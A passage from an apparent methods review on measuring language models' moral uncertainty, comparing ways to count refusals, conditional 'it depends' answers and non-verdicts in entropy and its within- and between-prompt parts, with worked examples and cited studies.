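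Macmillan-Scott and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds for their political results. For GPT-6 Luna, which answered nearly every question, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users had to be between 0.676 and 0.682 points. For Claude Haiku 5.5, which gave usable answers to 88% of these prompts after retries, the gap could be anywhere from −0.05 to 1.15, so even its direction was uncertain in the worst case. The range is wide partly because a missing answer could fall anywhere on the five-point scale. Counting every missing answer as neutral gave a gap of 0.55, close to the original 0.62, so only a rather extreme pattern of missing answers would reverse the result.

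### Putting weight on both verdicts

Dempster–Shafer theory gives the same interval for the share of "permissible" with the same weights of 0.45 on "permissible", 0.15 on "wrong" and 0.40 on the set {permissible, wrong}.

The theory assigns each verdict a belief, which is the weight that supports it specifically, and a plausibility, which is the total weight compatible with it. "Permissible" has a belief of 0.45 and a plausibility of 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85, which equal the worst-case bounds. "Wrong" has a belief of 0.15 and a plausibility of 0.55.

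Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues designed their measure, evidential semantic entropy, to detect factual errors. It allows for answers missing from the sample and for vague answers such as "Queen Elizabeth", which could mean either of two queens. In one of their examples, a model was asked who created the fictional detective Sergeant Cuff, and it answered "Charles Dickens" instead of Wilkie Collins. The sampled answers all had the same meaning, so ordinary semantic entropy was 0. But they accounted for only about 80% of the model's total probability, and the new measure gave 0.47 bits.

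They compared the method with seven others on four sets of questions, using ten models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all released in 2023. Across the 40 combinations of model and question set, it beat each of the other methods significantly more often than chance would predict. The improvements were usually small. On trivia questions, its score for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.832 for one Llama 2 model, compared with 0.817 for ordinary semantic entropy. For models trained to follow instructions, its advantage over kernel language entropy was not significant.

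These results don't test the extension of the method to refusals. The original procedure would probably cluster a sampled refusal like any other answer. It also needs output probabilities, and it needs short answers because any particular long answer is so improbable that nearly all the weight would go to unseen ones. The extension needs only counts, so it avoids both restrictions.

Evidential semantic entropy doesn't preserve the interval, however. It starts by treating the verdicts as unknown, but its last step divides them evenly, which gives the same 0.93 bits as the uncertainty treatment. That may work well for ranking factual answers by their risk of error, but a researcher who wants to avoid guessing the missing verdicts should stop at the belief and plausibility figures.

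### Models that never give a verdict

Excluding refusals leaves a model that always refuses without a score, because it has given no verdicts to count. Critics may see this as a failure, since a measure of moral uncertainty should presumably apply to the models most reluctant to judge.

For a single question, leaving the score blank seems better than entering 0 bits or 1 bit. A score of 0 would suggest a settled judgment and a score of 1 an even split, and the answers support neither. The worst-case range of 0 to 1 bit also records that the score is unknown, but in a form researchers can use in later calculations.

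Blanks cause more trouble in averages over many questions. Suppose a model would always give the same verdict on 50 easy questions and would split evenly between two verdicts on 50 hard ones, but refuses all the hard ones. Its true average is 0.5 bits, but the average over the questions it answers is 0. Letting each blank take any value from 0 to 1 bit puts the average between 0 and 0.5 bits, a range that at least includes the true average.

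Dropping a question for every model when one refuses it keeps comparisons fair but can remove the most contested material. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models' values with those of European survey respondents, leaves out of its main analysis any question that at least one model refused completely. These included the two questions that people most often declined to answer, which asked where they stood between left and right and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work.

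Macmillan-Scott and colleagues instead left Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite out of their analysis of prompts that described a user. The model gave a usable rating for only 59% of these prompts, even after retries. Most of its other replies were overviews of the issue without a rating, and allowing it ten times as many tokens in a test made no difference. It also failed to give a rating more often for conservative users than for liberal ones (47% versus 37%), and the researchers decided that matching the answered questions couldn't correct for this.

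## The case for reading "it depends" as verdicts on different cases

Leaving out an answer that contains verdicts is hard to justify. "It's permissible if she asked not to be told, and wrong otherwise" gives a verdict on every lie the question covers. The fourth treatment counts this answer as two verdicts, one for each case.

The question "Is it wrong to lie to a dying relative to spare them distress?" covers many possible acts, which differ in ways that matter morally. Similarly, if we ask whether a shop opens at nine and someone replies that it does on weekdays but not on Sundays, the reply is a complete answer to a question that didn't specify the day. We don't conclude that the person is unsure of the opening hours or has withheld an answer, and we don't treat "it depends on the day" as a third state that a shop can be in.

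The other treatments all handle such a reply badly. The conditional answer about the lie states two verdicts. If a model always gave that answer, putting it in a separate category would yield 0 bits of entropy, dividing it evenly between the verdicts would count it as complete doubt, and excluding it would yield no result.

People who judge real disputes also distinguish an incomplete question from an undecided judge. The Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied has a label for incomplete questions, INFO, short for "Not Enough Info". *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) defines INFO in its prompts as the label for posts whose author never clarifies details that would determine the true judgment.

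Such details are easy to find. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists 115,000 everyday actions and 578,000 contexts that make them more or less acceptable, about five per action. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. Language models wrote the contexts, and people rated 86% of a sample as valid. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments of blame, neutrality or support from 101 people on 300 scenarios built around only six actions. A system that learned which contexts changed those judgments matched people roughly twice as well as a language model prompted directly.

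### From a condition to an entropy

To apply this treatment, the researcher first extracts the condition from the answer (here, whether the relative asked not to be told) and writes a clarified prompt for each case. One might begin "Your dying relative has asked not to hear bad news", and the other "Your dying relative has asked for the truth". The researcher then samples verdicts on each prompt and combines them, weighting each case by how likely it is.

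The original answer often doesn't contain all the verdicts, because many conditional answers judge only one case. "It's permissible if she asked not to be told" suggests that the lie is otherwise wrong without saying so. A model may also fail to follow the condition it has stated, and sampling on the clarified prompts tests for this.

If case c has weight w(c), the combined probability of verdict v is

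P(v) = Σ w(c) P(v | c),

and the total entropy has two parts:

H(V) = Σ w(c) H(V | c) + I(V; C).

The first part is the average entropy within the clarified cases. The second part is the mutual information between verdict and case, which is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which case applies.

Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and the model always answers "permissible" in one and "wrong" in the other. The combined verdicts split evenly, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The entropy within each case is 0, so the whole bit comes from not knowing which case applies.

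The clarified prompts replace the whole original sample, including its unconditional answers. In the twenty-answer example, the nine flat answers of "permissible" may rest on the assumption that the relative didn't want to know, and the three answers of "wrong" on the opposite assumption. The split between them may then reflect different readings of the question rather than disagreement about right and wrong.

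### Who sets the weights

The result depends on the weights. Suppose the model answers "permissible" 95% of the time when the relative has asked not to be told and 20% of the time when she has asked for the truth. The table shows the results of combining these verdicts under different weights.

| Weight on "asked not to be told" | Total | Within cases | From not knowing the case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
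| 1 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The person asking often knows which case applies, so that case gets a weight of 1 and the other gets 0. A researcher studying typical users could estimate how often dying relatives ask for the truth, perhaps from a survey of hospices. The researcher could also ask the model how common each case is, but the result would then measure the model's beliefs about families as well as its moral judgments.

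The entropy under equal weights depends on how finely the researcher divides the cases, so equal weights are not neutral. If the model is certain of opposite verdicts in the two cases, equal weights give 1 bit. If the researcher splits "asked not to be told" into "asked in writing" and "asked aloud", equal weights put two thirds of the total on "permissible" and the entropy falls to 0.92 bits, although neither the lie nor the model has changed.

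The entropy for each clarified prompt doesn't depend on the weights, so it is more useful than the total when nobody can defend a particular set of weights. In the example, these entropies are 0.29 and 0.72 bits.

### Input clarification ensembling

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) already applies this method to questions of fact, such as "Who is the president of this country?" A clarifying model writes possible completions, such as "This country refers to the US", and the same model or another answers each clarified question. The formula is the one above, with answers in place of verdicts. Each completion is weighted by how often the clarifying model tends to write it.

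Hou and colleagues call the mutual information aleatoric uncertainty, because it comes from ambiguity in the question. They treat the average entropy within clarified questions as epistemic, while acknowledging that this departs from the traditional definition. (The usual Bayesian decomposition attaches the two labels the other way round.)

The main test was whether the aleatoric part of the uncertainty could identify questions that annotators had marked as ambiguous. They sampled ten answers per prompt from GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete. In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance.

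| Method | Ambiguous factual questions | Ambiguous instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Clarifications written by a GPT model | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Ordinary semantic entropy was barely better than chance on the factual questions, because a model's answers can vary when it doesn't know the answer as well as when the question is ambiguous. The gap between the last two rows suggests that the hardest step is finding the right clarifications, which is a concern for ethics because no dataset supplies a definitive list of them.

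*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) keeps the clarifications but replaces the clusters with degrees of similarity, as kernel language entropy does.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that answers can be a poor guide to ambiguity. Two readings of a question may lead to the same answer, so the method misses the ambiguity. Answers may also vary under a single reading because of gaps in the model's knowledge, and the method counts some of that variation as aleatoric uncertainty. The paper therefore groups the interpretations and leaves the answers out.

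For moral questions, the first problem is arguably an advantage. A question may leave open whether the relative asked in writing or aloud, but a researcher studying verdicts has no reason to count that ambiguity if the verdict is the same either way. The second problem remains. If two clarified prompts are each equally likely to produce either verdict, ten samples from each will show, on average, about 0.04 bits of apparent dependence on the case by chance.

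A badly written clarification can also distort the result. For example, "She asked for the truth, so you would be betraying her" supplies both a fact and a moral judgment. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) points out that earlier work had never formally defined a valid clarification, and proposes conditions for one. A version for moral questions would at least have to rule out clarifications that imply the verdict.

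### Catered food and a cold

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, estimated aleatoric uncertainty on moral questions differently. They added a rephrased version of the question they wanted answered, with an answer predicted by the model, to a prompt of worked examples and measured the entropy that remained. The lowest average they could reach this way is an upper bound on the aleatoric uncertainty.

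They tested this on 60 moral questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Each question describes two actions and asks which, if either, is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. The model answered 68.3% correctly. Accuracy rose to 72.2% when the researchers dropped the 10% of questions with the highest aleatoric uncertainty, and to 70.4% when they instead dropped the 10% with the highest total uncertainty. Those scores are 39 and 38 correct answers out of 54, so the difference is only weak evidence about which measure is better.

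A more informative example among the dropped questions included the sentence "I protected the catered food from my cold", and only the aleatoric measure flagged it for removal. Jayasekera and colleagues explain that the narrator did nothing wrong if they stayed away from the event, but may have acted wrongly if they attended and only kept away from the food, since they could still have spread germs. The exam allowed only "wrong" or "not wrong" for each action, so a model could not answer that it depended on whether the narrator attended, even if it detected the ambiguity. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require giving the model both versions and checking whether its verdict changed.

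### Finding conditions that change the verdict

The earlier *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) trained a system to look for such conditions by asking clarifying questions, such as "Why did you lie to your friend?" During training, a second model generated one answer that would make the act more acceptable and one that would make it less so. Delphi, a model trained to predict people's moral judgments, then rated both versions of the situation as bad, OK or good. The system received a larger reward when the two ratings were further apart.

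Pyatkin and colleagues measured distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals I(V; C) for two cases with equal weights. In effect, they trained their system to find the condition that accounts for the most uncertainty about the verdict.

They tested it on 500 situations. For 44% of its questions, people could think of both an answer that would support their initial judgment and one that would weaken it, compared with 37% for simple "why" questions. Only a quarter of the imagined answers flipped Delphi's judgment, so a condition can be relevant without reversing the verdict.

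People also disagree about which clarifying question to ask. Pyatkin and colleagues had five people write a clarifying question for each of 6,425 situations, and two or more people wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of situations. For "tipping people decently", one asked whether the service was good and another asked whether the person could afford to tip. Two researchers who applied the conditional treatment to the same moral question could easily choose different conditions and get different entropies.

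Models may be no better at choosing relevant conditions. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had people compare answers from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the best answers from laypeople. One criterion was how well each answer identified further information that might be relevant. On this criterion, four of the six models did better than the laypeople on scenarios from published research, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash did better on new scenarios that mixed relevant and irrelevant details. Newer models may do better, but a condition named by a model still needs testing.

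In more recent models, the effect of a condition can be small. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took 302 of the ambiguous dilemmas from Scherrer and colleagues' MoralChoice survey and added context that favoured breaking a moral rule, for example by turning a stranger into a family member or making the benefits explicit. Across 22 models, most average shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule.

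A shift of that size adds very little entropy. If a model breaks the rule 20% of the time in one case and 30% in the other, and the cases are equally likely, not knowing the case adds only 0.01 bits. A model that said "it depends on whether she is family" but shifted by only ten percentage points would have greatly overstated how much the condition matters. But these shifts are averages, and some dilemmas may have shifted much more. The researchers also chose the contexts themselves, so the results don't show how well models follow conditions that the models themselves state.

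Clarified prompts may also exaggerate a condition's importance. Kilov and colleagues note that readers expect any detail in a short scenario to matter, so adding "she asked for the truth" also hints that this should affect the answer. A third prompt with an irrelevant detail added would give the researcher a baseline for this effect.

### Conditions that are moral claims

The treatment works best when the condition is factual, such as whether the relative asked for the truth, because someone could find that out without settling any moral question. It works less well for "It depends on whether you value honesty more than comfort", because how to weigh the two is much of the original question.

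A researcher could still write two clarified prompts, one stating that honesty matters more and the other that comfort does. The model's answer would probably be "wrong" to the first and "permissible" to the second. With equal weights, this gives 1 bit of entropy from not knowing which case applies and 0 bits within each case, the same as for the factual condition. But a model that was uncertain whether honesty or comfort matters more would produce the same figures, and the calculation would count its moral uncertainty as ambiguity in the question.

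Models are good at reaching verdicts from values they are given. For *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) described characters facing 345 high-stakes dilemmas and asked models whether each character would find an action acceptable. When the character acknowledged two values but put one first, GPT-5 gave the intended answer 95.4% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 95.2%. High agreement within such prompts shows that a model can reason from a stated priority, but it isn't evidence that the model has settled on a priority itself.

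One reply is that if the rightness of the lie really does depend on the asker's values, those values are facts about the case, and the model is right to leave them open. The *CAP-like Trilemma* paper makes a similar argument. Someone who thinks the lie is right or wrong whatever the asker values will reject this reading. The choice of how to count such answers therefore depends on a dispute about the nature of morality that no sampling procedure can resolve.

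The table sorts some typical conditions.

| "It depends on..." | Kind of condition | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "whether she asked for the truth" | Factual | Asking the family |
| "whether the news would distress her" | Factual | Evidence about her, though it may be inconclusive |
| "whether she has a right to know" | Evaluative | Moral argument |
| "whether the lie would really harm her" | Mixed | Facts about its effects and a view of what counts as harm |
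| "whether you value honesty more" | Disputed | Asking the user, if the user's values decide the matter, and otherwise moral argument |

A sensible default is to write clarified prompts when an answer depends on facts, and to count the answer as indecision about the moral question when it depends on values. Researchers who think the user's values decide the matter can also report the calculation with those values specified in the prompt.

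### Answers that stay undecided

A bare "it depends" states no condition for the researcher to extract. The researcher can ask the model what its answer depends on, or have a second model suggest conditions, as Hou and colleagues did. With the first method, the model may invent a condition only because it was asked. The second method replaces the original model's judgment of what matters with another model's. Either way, the researcher can check the condition with the clarified prompts. If the model gives the same verdict whatever the condition, its original answer wasn't a conditional verdict on that condition, and it belongs with the other expressions of indecision.

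The model can also answer a clarified prompt with another "it depends". If the prompt says that the relative asked for the truth, the model might say that the lie is wrong only if she was lucid when she asked. The researcher can clarify again, and the entropy remains consistent because each round adds its own term. Suppose that the model always answers "permissible" if she asked not to be told. If she asked for the truth, it always answers "wrong" when she was lucid and "permissible" when she wasn't. With equal weights at each step, three quarters of the combined verdicts are "permissible" and the total entropy is 0.81 bits. The first condition accounts for 0.31 bits and the second for 0.50, so no entropy remains within the cases.

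If the researcher stops after the first round and divides the remaining "it depends" answers evenly, the total is still 0.81 bits, but the 0.50 now counts as doubt within a case. The model's apparent doubt therefore depends on when the researcher stops. Hou and colleagues found that a second round on their factual questions detected much less ambiguity than the first. Moral questions may need more rounds, since people can keep thinking of exceptions.

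Some questions can't be settled by adding facts. In another part of their test, Lee and colleagues described characters who endorsed two conflicting values equally, so the intended answer was "Ambiguous". Three annotators who didn't know the intended answers agreed almost perfectly across the dataset, but GPT-5 gave the intended answer to only 24% of these questions and Claude 4 Sonnet to 51%. The written reasoning of two other models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-3.1, often included phrases such as "might be acceptable" before a definite answer. So low entropy on a clarified prompt may mean that the model has overlooked a tie between values.

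When an answer is a tie, or is still "it depends" after the last round, the researcher has to count it as a separate category, or as uncertainty, or as missing data. Refusals and both-sides summaries in the original sample require the same choice, because they contain no condition to clarify. The conditional treatment therefore has to be combined with one of the other three, and researchers who use it should report how many answers remained undecided after each round.

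## How the treatment changes total uncertainty and its aleatoric and epistemic parts

Reading "it depends" as verdicts on different cases requires new samples from clarified prompts. The other three treatments need only the twenty answers already collected (nine "permissible", three "wrong" and eight non-verdict). Across those three, the highest total uncertainty is about two and a half times the lowest.

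| Treatment | Total for the twenty answers |
| --- | --- |
| Separate category for each kind of non-verdict answer | 2.06 bits |
| One separate category | 1.46 |
| Even division between the two verdicts | 0.93 |
| Missing data, excluded | 0.81 |
| Missing data, worst-case bounds | 0.61 to 1 |
| Verdicts on different cases | Needs new samples |

The treatment can also change how questions rank by entropy. This matters more than the gaps themselves because researchers mostly use entropy to compare questions or models. Suppose prompt A draws ten "permissible" and ten non-verdict answers, and prompt B draws fourteen "permissible" and six "wrong".

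| Treatment | Prompt A | Prompt B | More uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One separate category | 1.00 bits | 0.88 bits | A |
| Even division | 0.81 | 0.88 | B |
| Missing data, excluded | 0 | 0.88 | B |
| Missing data, worst-case bounds | 0 to 1 | 0.88 | Unknown |

The reversal doesn't depend on A having exactly ten non-verdict answers. If A's verdicts are all "permissible", its entropy is h(r) with a separate category and h(r/2) with even division, where r is the non-verdict share and h is the entropy of a two-way split. A is more uncertain than B with a separate category when it has between 7 and 13 non-verdict answers out of twenty, and with even division when it has 13 or more. The two treatments agree on the order only if A has at most five non-verdict answers, or exactly thirteen.

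Someone who wants to predict the next reply should rank prompt A higher, because its replies are harder to guess. But someone studying moral disagreement should rank prompt B higher, because only there does the model contradict itself about whether the act is wrong.

### Splitting the total

A researcher can find out how much of the uncertainty comes from the phrasing of the question by asking it in several wordings and splitting the total uncertainty into two parts, using the same formula as for clarified cases.

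Let p(w) be the weight given to wording w, and P(v | w) the share of answers with outcome v under that wording. The pooled share is P(v) = Σ p(w) P(v | w), and the total uncertainty is the entropy of the pooled shares. Writing out the first P(v) in the entropy formula gives

H(V) = −Σ p(w) Σ P(v | w) log₂ P(v),

where the outer sum runs over wordings and the inner one over outcomes. Since log₂ P(v) = log₂ P(v | w) − log₂[P(v | w)/P(v)], this becomes

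H(V) = Σ p(w) H(V | w) + Σ p(w) Σ P(v | w) log₂[P(v | w)/P(v)].

The first term is the within-prompt uncertainty, the average entropy at a fixed wording. The second is the between-prompt uncertainty, or the mutual information between wording and answer, I(V; W). It measures how much the answers to each wording differ from the pooled answers, and it is zero only if every wording produces the same distribution of answers. Walha and colleagues prove that a similar split exists for any concave measure of uncertainty, one where the pooled distribution's uncertainty is never less than the average uncertainty of its parts.

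Now suppose that one wording of the question about the dying relative always draws a refusal, and another always draws "permissible". With equal weights, the treatments give these results:

| Treatment | Total | Within-prompt | Between-prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One separate category | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Even division | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Missing data, excluded | 0 | 0 | No comparison possible |

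When refusals form a separate category, each wording has a single predictable outcome, so the full 1 bit of entropy comes from the difference between the wordings. When refusals are split evenly between the two verdicts, the first wording has 1 bit of entropy and the second has none, for an average of 0.50. The pooled answers are then three quarters "permissible", which gives a total of 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 come from the difference between wordings. Excluding refusals removes the first wording, so there is nothing to compare with the second.

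The same behaviour therefore counts as pure sensitivity to wording, as partly doubt, or as no uncertainty. Worst-case bounds don't resolve this ambiguity either, because all three figures are zero if the refusals stand in for "permissible" verdicts, while the total and the between-prompt part are both 1 bit if they stand in for "wrong".

A second model might refuse half the time under both wordings and otherwise answer "permissible". Its pooled answers match those of the first model, so its total uncertainty is the same, but all of it is within-prompt. This is 1 bit if refusals are a separate category and 0.81 bits if they are divided evenly. Excluding refusals gives zero for both models, so it can't distinguish refusals that occur equally under both wordings from refusals triggered by a phrase.

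Real differences are usually less extreme. In the example from the missing-data section, one wording drew 90 "permissible" and 10 "wrong" answers, while another, which mentioned religion, drew 80 refusals and 10 of each verdict.

| Treatment | Total | Within-prompt | Between-prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One separate category | 1.36 bits | 0.70 bits | 0.67 bits |
| Even division | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
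| Exclusion, wordings weighted equally | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Exclusion, all verdicts pooled | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |

The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding. The first form of exclusion and even division give the same result here only because the second wording's verdicts already split evenly. Pooling the verdicts gives the second wording a sixth of the weight instead of half, which hides most of its effect.

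The separate category produces by far the largest between-prompt figure, but the chain rule for mutual information shows where it comes from:

I(all answers; W) = I(R; W) + (1 − r) I(verdict; W | a verdict was given),

where R records whether an answer gives a verdict. In this example, I(R; W) is 0.61 bits and the second term is 0.06. Nearly all of the apparent sensitivity to wording is a change in how often the model refuses. Researchers who use a separate category should report the two terms individually, since a reader might otherwise take 0.67 bits to mean that mentioning religion changes the model's view of the lie.

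Small samples also distort the split. They usually make entropy estimates too low, and the error is larger for each wording than for the pooled answers, so some within-prompt uncertainty is counted as between-prompt. With six wordings, a model that picked one of two verdicts at random for each answer would appear to have about 0.06 bits of wording sensitivity with ten answers per wording, and about 0.14 with five.

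Verdict flips are an even rougher guide to wording sensitivity. If a model splits evenly between two verdicts, its second answer differs from its first half the time even when the wording is unchanged. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore measured the spread of repeated judgments before testing nearly 30,000 altered versions of 2,939 Reddit disputes on four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Verdicts that varied more at baseline were also less stable when the disputes were altered.

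### MoralChoice's two measures

Scherrer and colleagues used this split in their 2023 survey, under different names. They asked about each scenario in six question forms and reported two figures. The first, QF-E, is the average entropy at a fixed form, which is the within-prompt uncertainty. The second, question-form consistency or QF-C, is 1 minus the average divergence of each form's answers from the pooled answers, which is 1 minus the between-prompt uncertainty. In bits,

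total = QF-E + (1 − QF-C).

They used the two figures to explain high totals. In the easy scenarios, six of the smallest models were unusually uncertain. The three from OpenAI were uncertain mostly because their answers changed with the question template and the order of the options. The three from Google and BigScience were fairly consistent across question forms but uncertain within each one. The totals alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

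The researchers called a model uncertain if its QF-E exceeded 0.7 and inconsistent if its QF-C fell below 0.6. With two possible actions, total uncertainty can't exceed 1 bit, so no model can be both uncertain and inconsistent by these definitions. A model may look consistent only because its uncertainty within each question form is so high that its answers can't differ much between forms.

The refusals that the survey excluded did not affect either figure, but its default likelihood of 0.5 for forms with no valid answer affects both. The table shows how this default affects a model that always chooses the first action in some forms and always refuses in the rest. The last column shows what the consistency score would be if refusals were counted as a separate category.

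| Forms refused, out of six | Total | QF-E | QF-C | QF-C with a separate category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each fully refused form adds a sixth of a bit to QF-E. QF-C falls at first, then recovers as more forms are refused. It never drops below 0.68, so this model would count as consistent in every row under the survey's threshold. With a separate category for refusals, it would be inconsistent in every row except the first and last. Few models in the survey refused often enough for this to matter much, but the default would be a poor choice for a model whose refusals depend heavily on the question form.

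### A split across scenarios

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to something other than wording. They measured the uncertainty of 32 open models about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Vicuna families. The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions, such as age, social status, obedience to the law and the number of people saved.

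Their method did not allow for a non-verdict answer. The prompt asked for "Case 1" or "Case 2" in one word, and the researchers began the model's reply with the word "Case". They then read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the two tokens had 98.4% of the probability on average. This shows that the models followed the format, but it is weak evidence of how often they would have refused, because a refusal is unlikely once the reply begins with "Case".

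*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* limited models to "A" or "B" on the MoralChoice scenarios, partly to reduce invalid responses, but allowed "more information required" as one of five verdicts on Reddit disputes.

Kwon and colleagues defined total entropy as the entropy of a model's average choice over all the scenarios in a dimension. Conditional entropy is the average entropy within a scenario, and mutual information is total entropy minus conditional entropy. Mutual information here reflects differences between moral situations, not between descriptions of one situation. Suppose a model is certain in every scenario but chooses one way in half of them and the other way in the rest. Its total entropy is 1 bit, its conditional entropy is 0 and its mutual information is 1 bit, but it may simply be responding to morally relevant facts.

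In the paper's main experiment, the researchers switched on attention dropout, which randomly disables some of the connections a model uses to draw on earlier words, at rates of 5% and 10%. Across the 288 combinations of model and dimension, total entropy and mutual information rose with the dropout rate, and both changes were highly significant. Conditional entropy did not change significantly (p = 1 after correction for multiple tests).

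At the 10% dropout rate, 24 of the 32 models also moved closer to the preferences of people who had judged similar dilemmas, and larger increases in mutual information tended to accompany larger improvements. Kwon and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of reducing overconfidence. But conditional entropy, which measures average doubt about each scenario, barely changed. It is more accurate to say that the models' choices came to differ more from one scenario to the next. Some of that could be noise, because if each scenario received a single pass with its own random dropout pattern, differences between the patterns would count as differences between scenarios.

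If each scenario were run many times with different dropout patterns, the variation between runs would approximate disagreement between slightly different versions of the model, which many researchers call epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information in the paper is a different quantity, although it has the same name and formula.

### Opposite labels for the same part

Which part is aleatoric and which is epistemic depends on what the researcher varied and how they interpret the variation, not on the formula.

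The usual Bayesian decomposition, which Jayasekera and colleagues adopt, varies the model's parameters. Plausible versions of the model may disagree because the training data didn't settle which one is right, so the uncertainty due to their disagreement is epistemic. Whatever uncertainty remains within each version is aleatoric. This is hard to apply directly to large language models because, as Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, the mutual information between parameters and answers has no tractable estimator for models of that size.

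Researchers therefore often vary the input, which takes less compute than varying the model. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, asked factual questions in several paraphrases. They call differences in the answers across paraphrases epistemic, because a model that had learned what the question means should respond to each paraphrase in the same way. Hou and colleagues varied clarifications of the question, and call the uncertainty from differences between clarifications aleatoric. Walha and colleagues follow Hou and colleagues, and state that replacing different models with different clarifications swaps the aleatoric and epistemic labels.

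| Source | What varies | Within part | Between part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jayasekera and colleagues | Model parameters | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Cox and colleagues | Paraphrases | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Hou and colleagues; Walha and colleagues | Clarifications | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Scherrer and colleagues | Question forms | Ambiguity to the model | Inconsistency |
| Kwon and colleagues | Scenarios | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |

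Jayasekera and colleagues and Hou and colleagues disagree less than they seem to, because both treat ambiguity in a question as aleatoric. In the example of the narrator who protected catered food from a cold, it is unclear whether the narrator attended the event. That ambiguity remains when the parameters change, so it falls in the within part. If a researcher instead wrote one prompt for each possibility, the ambiguity would move to the between part but still be called aleatoric.

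Other disagreements are real. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls uncertainty from variation in prompting aleatoric, whereas Cox and colleagues call variation between paraphrases epistemic. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) varies the decoding strategy, the rule for picking each next token, and calls the uncertainty due to differences between strategies epistemic. This part made up 65% to 72% of the total for two base models and 39% to 51% for models trained to follow instructions. But the person running the model chooses the decoding strategy, so these differences are hard to interpret as knowledge the model lacks.

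The aleatoric and epistemic labels are even less stable for answers that give no verdict. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, define semantic entropy at fixed parameters as aleatoric and disagreement with other plausible parameters as epistemic. In their example, a user asks for a way to measure the Hubble constant. Two valid methods form two clusters, and the variation between them counts as aleatoric. An apology that refers the user to an expert forms another cluster, which Park and Cho treat as epistemic because it suggests missing knowledge. Yet if one model gave a valid method half the time and the apology half the time, their formula would count the entire one bit of entropy as aleatoric. The formula classifies uncertainty by whether answers vary within one set of parameters or between sets, which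 may not match what the answers express.

The same problem appears in the two-wording example. Under Cox and colleagues' labels, counting refusals as a separate category makes the 1 bit of uncertainty entirely epistemic, while dividing them evenly gives 0.50 bits aleatoric and 0.31 bits epistemic. If the two prompts were clarifications and we used Hou and colleagues' labels, a separate category would make the 1 bit entirely aleatoric, and even division would give 0.50 bits epistemic and 0.31 bits aleatoric. The refusals and the "permissible" answers are the same in all four cases.

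Cox and colleagues also propose a ratio for the share of uncertainty that comes from wording. They divide the between-wording part by the total, adding 0.0001 to the numerator and 0.0002 to the denominator so that the ratio is defined when the total is zero. They calculate both parts from the variance of numerical representations of the answers, but the ratio also works for entropy. In the two-wording example, it is about 1 with a separate category and 0.38 with even division. If a researcher excludes the refusals and records both parts as zero, the ratio is exactly 0.5, which would suggest that wording accounts for half of the uncertainty even though the recorded total is zero.

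Replacing entropy with variance doesn't remove the problem. Grünefeld and colleagues report criticism of the entropy-based split and mostly use variance for the epistemic part. For the outcome "permissible" in the same example, putting answers without a clear verdict in a separate category gives a total variance of 0.25, all of it between wordings. Dividing them evenly between the verdicts gives 0.19, a third of it between wordings.

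### Whether the labels suit moral questions

Some researchers doubt that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" suit language models, even for questions of fact. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that established definitions conflict even in a simple case. Suppose the evidence leaves only two possible models of a yes-or-no outcome, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it is defined by how many models remain plausible, because only two are left. Under a third definition, based on how close the question is to the training data, it can't be determined without further information.

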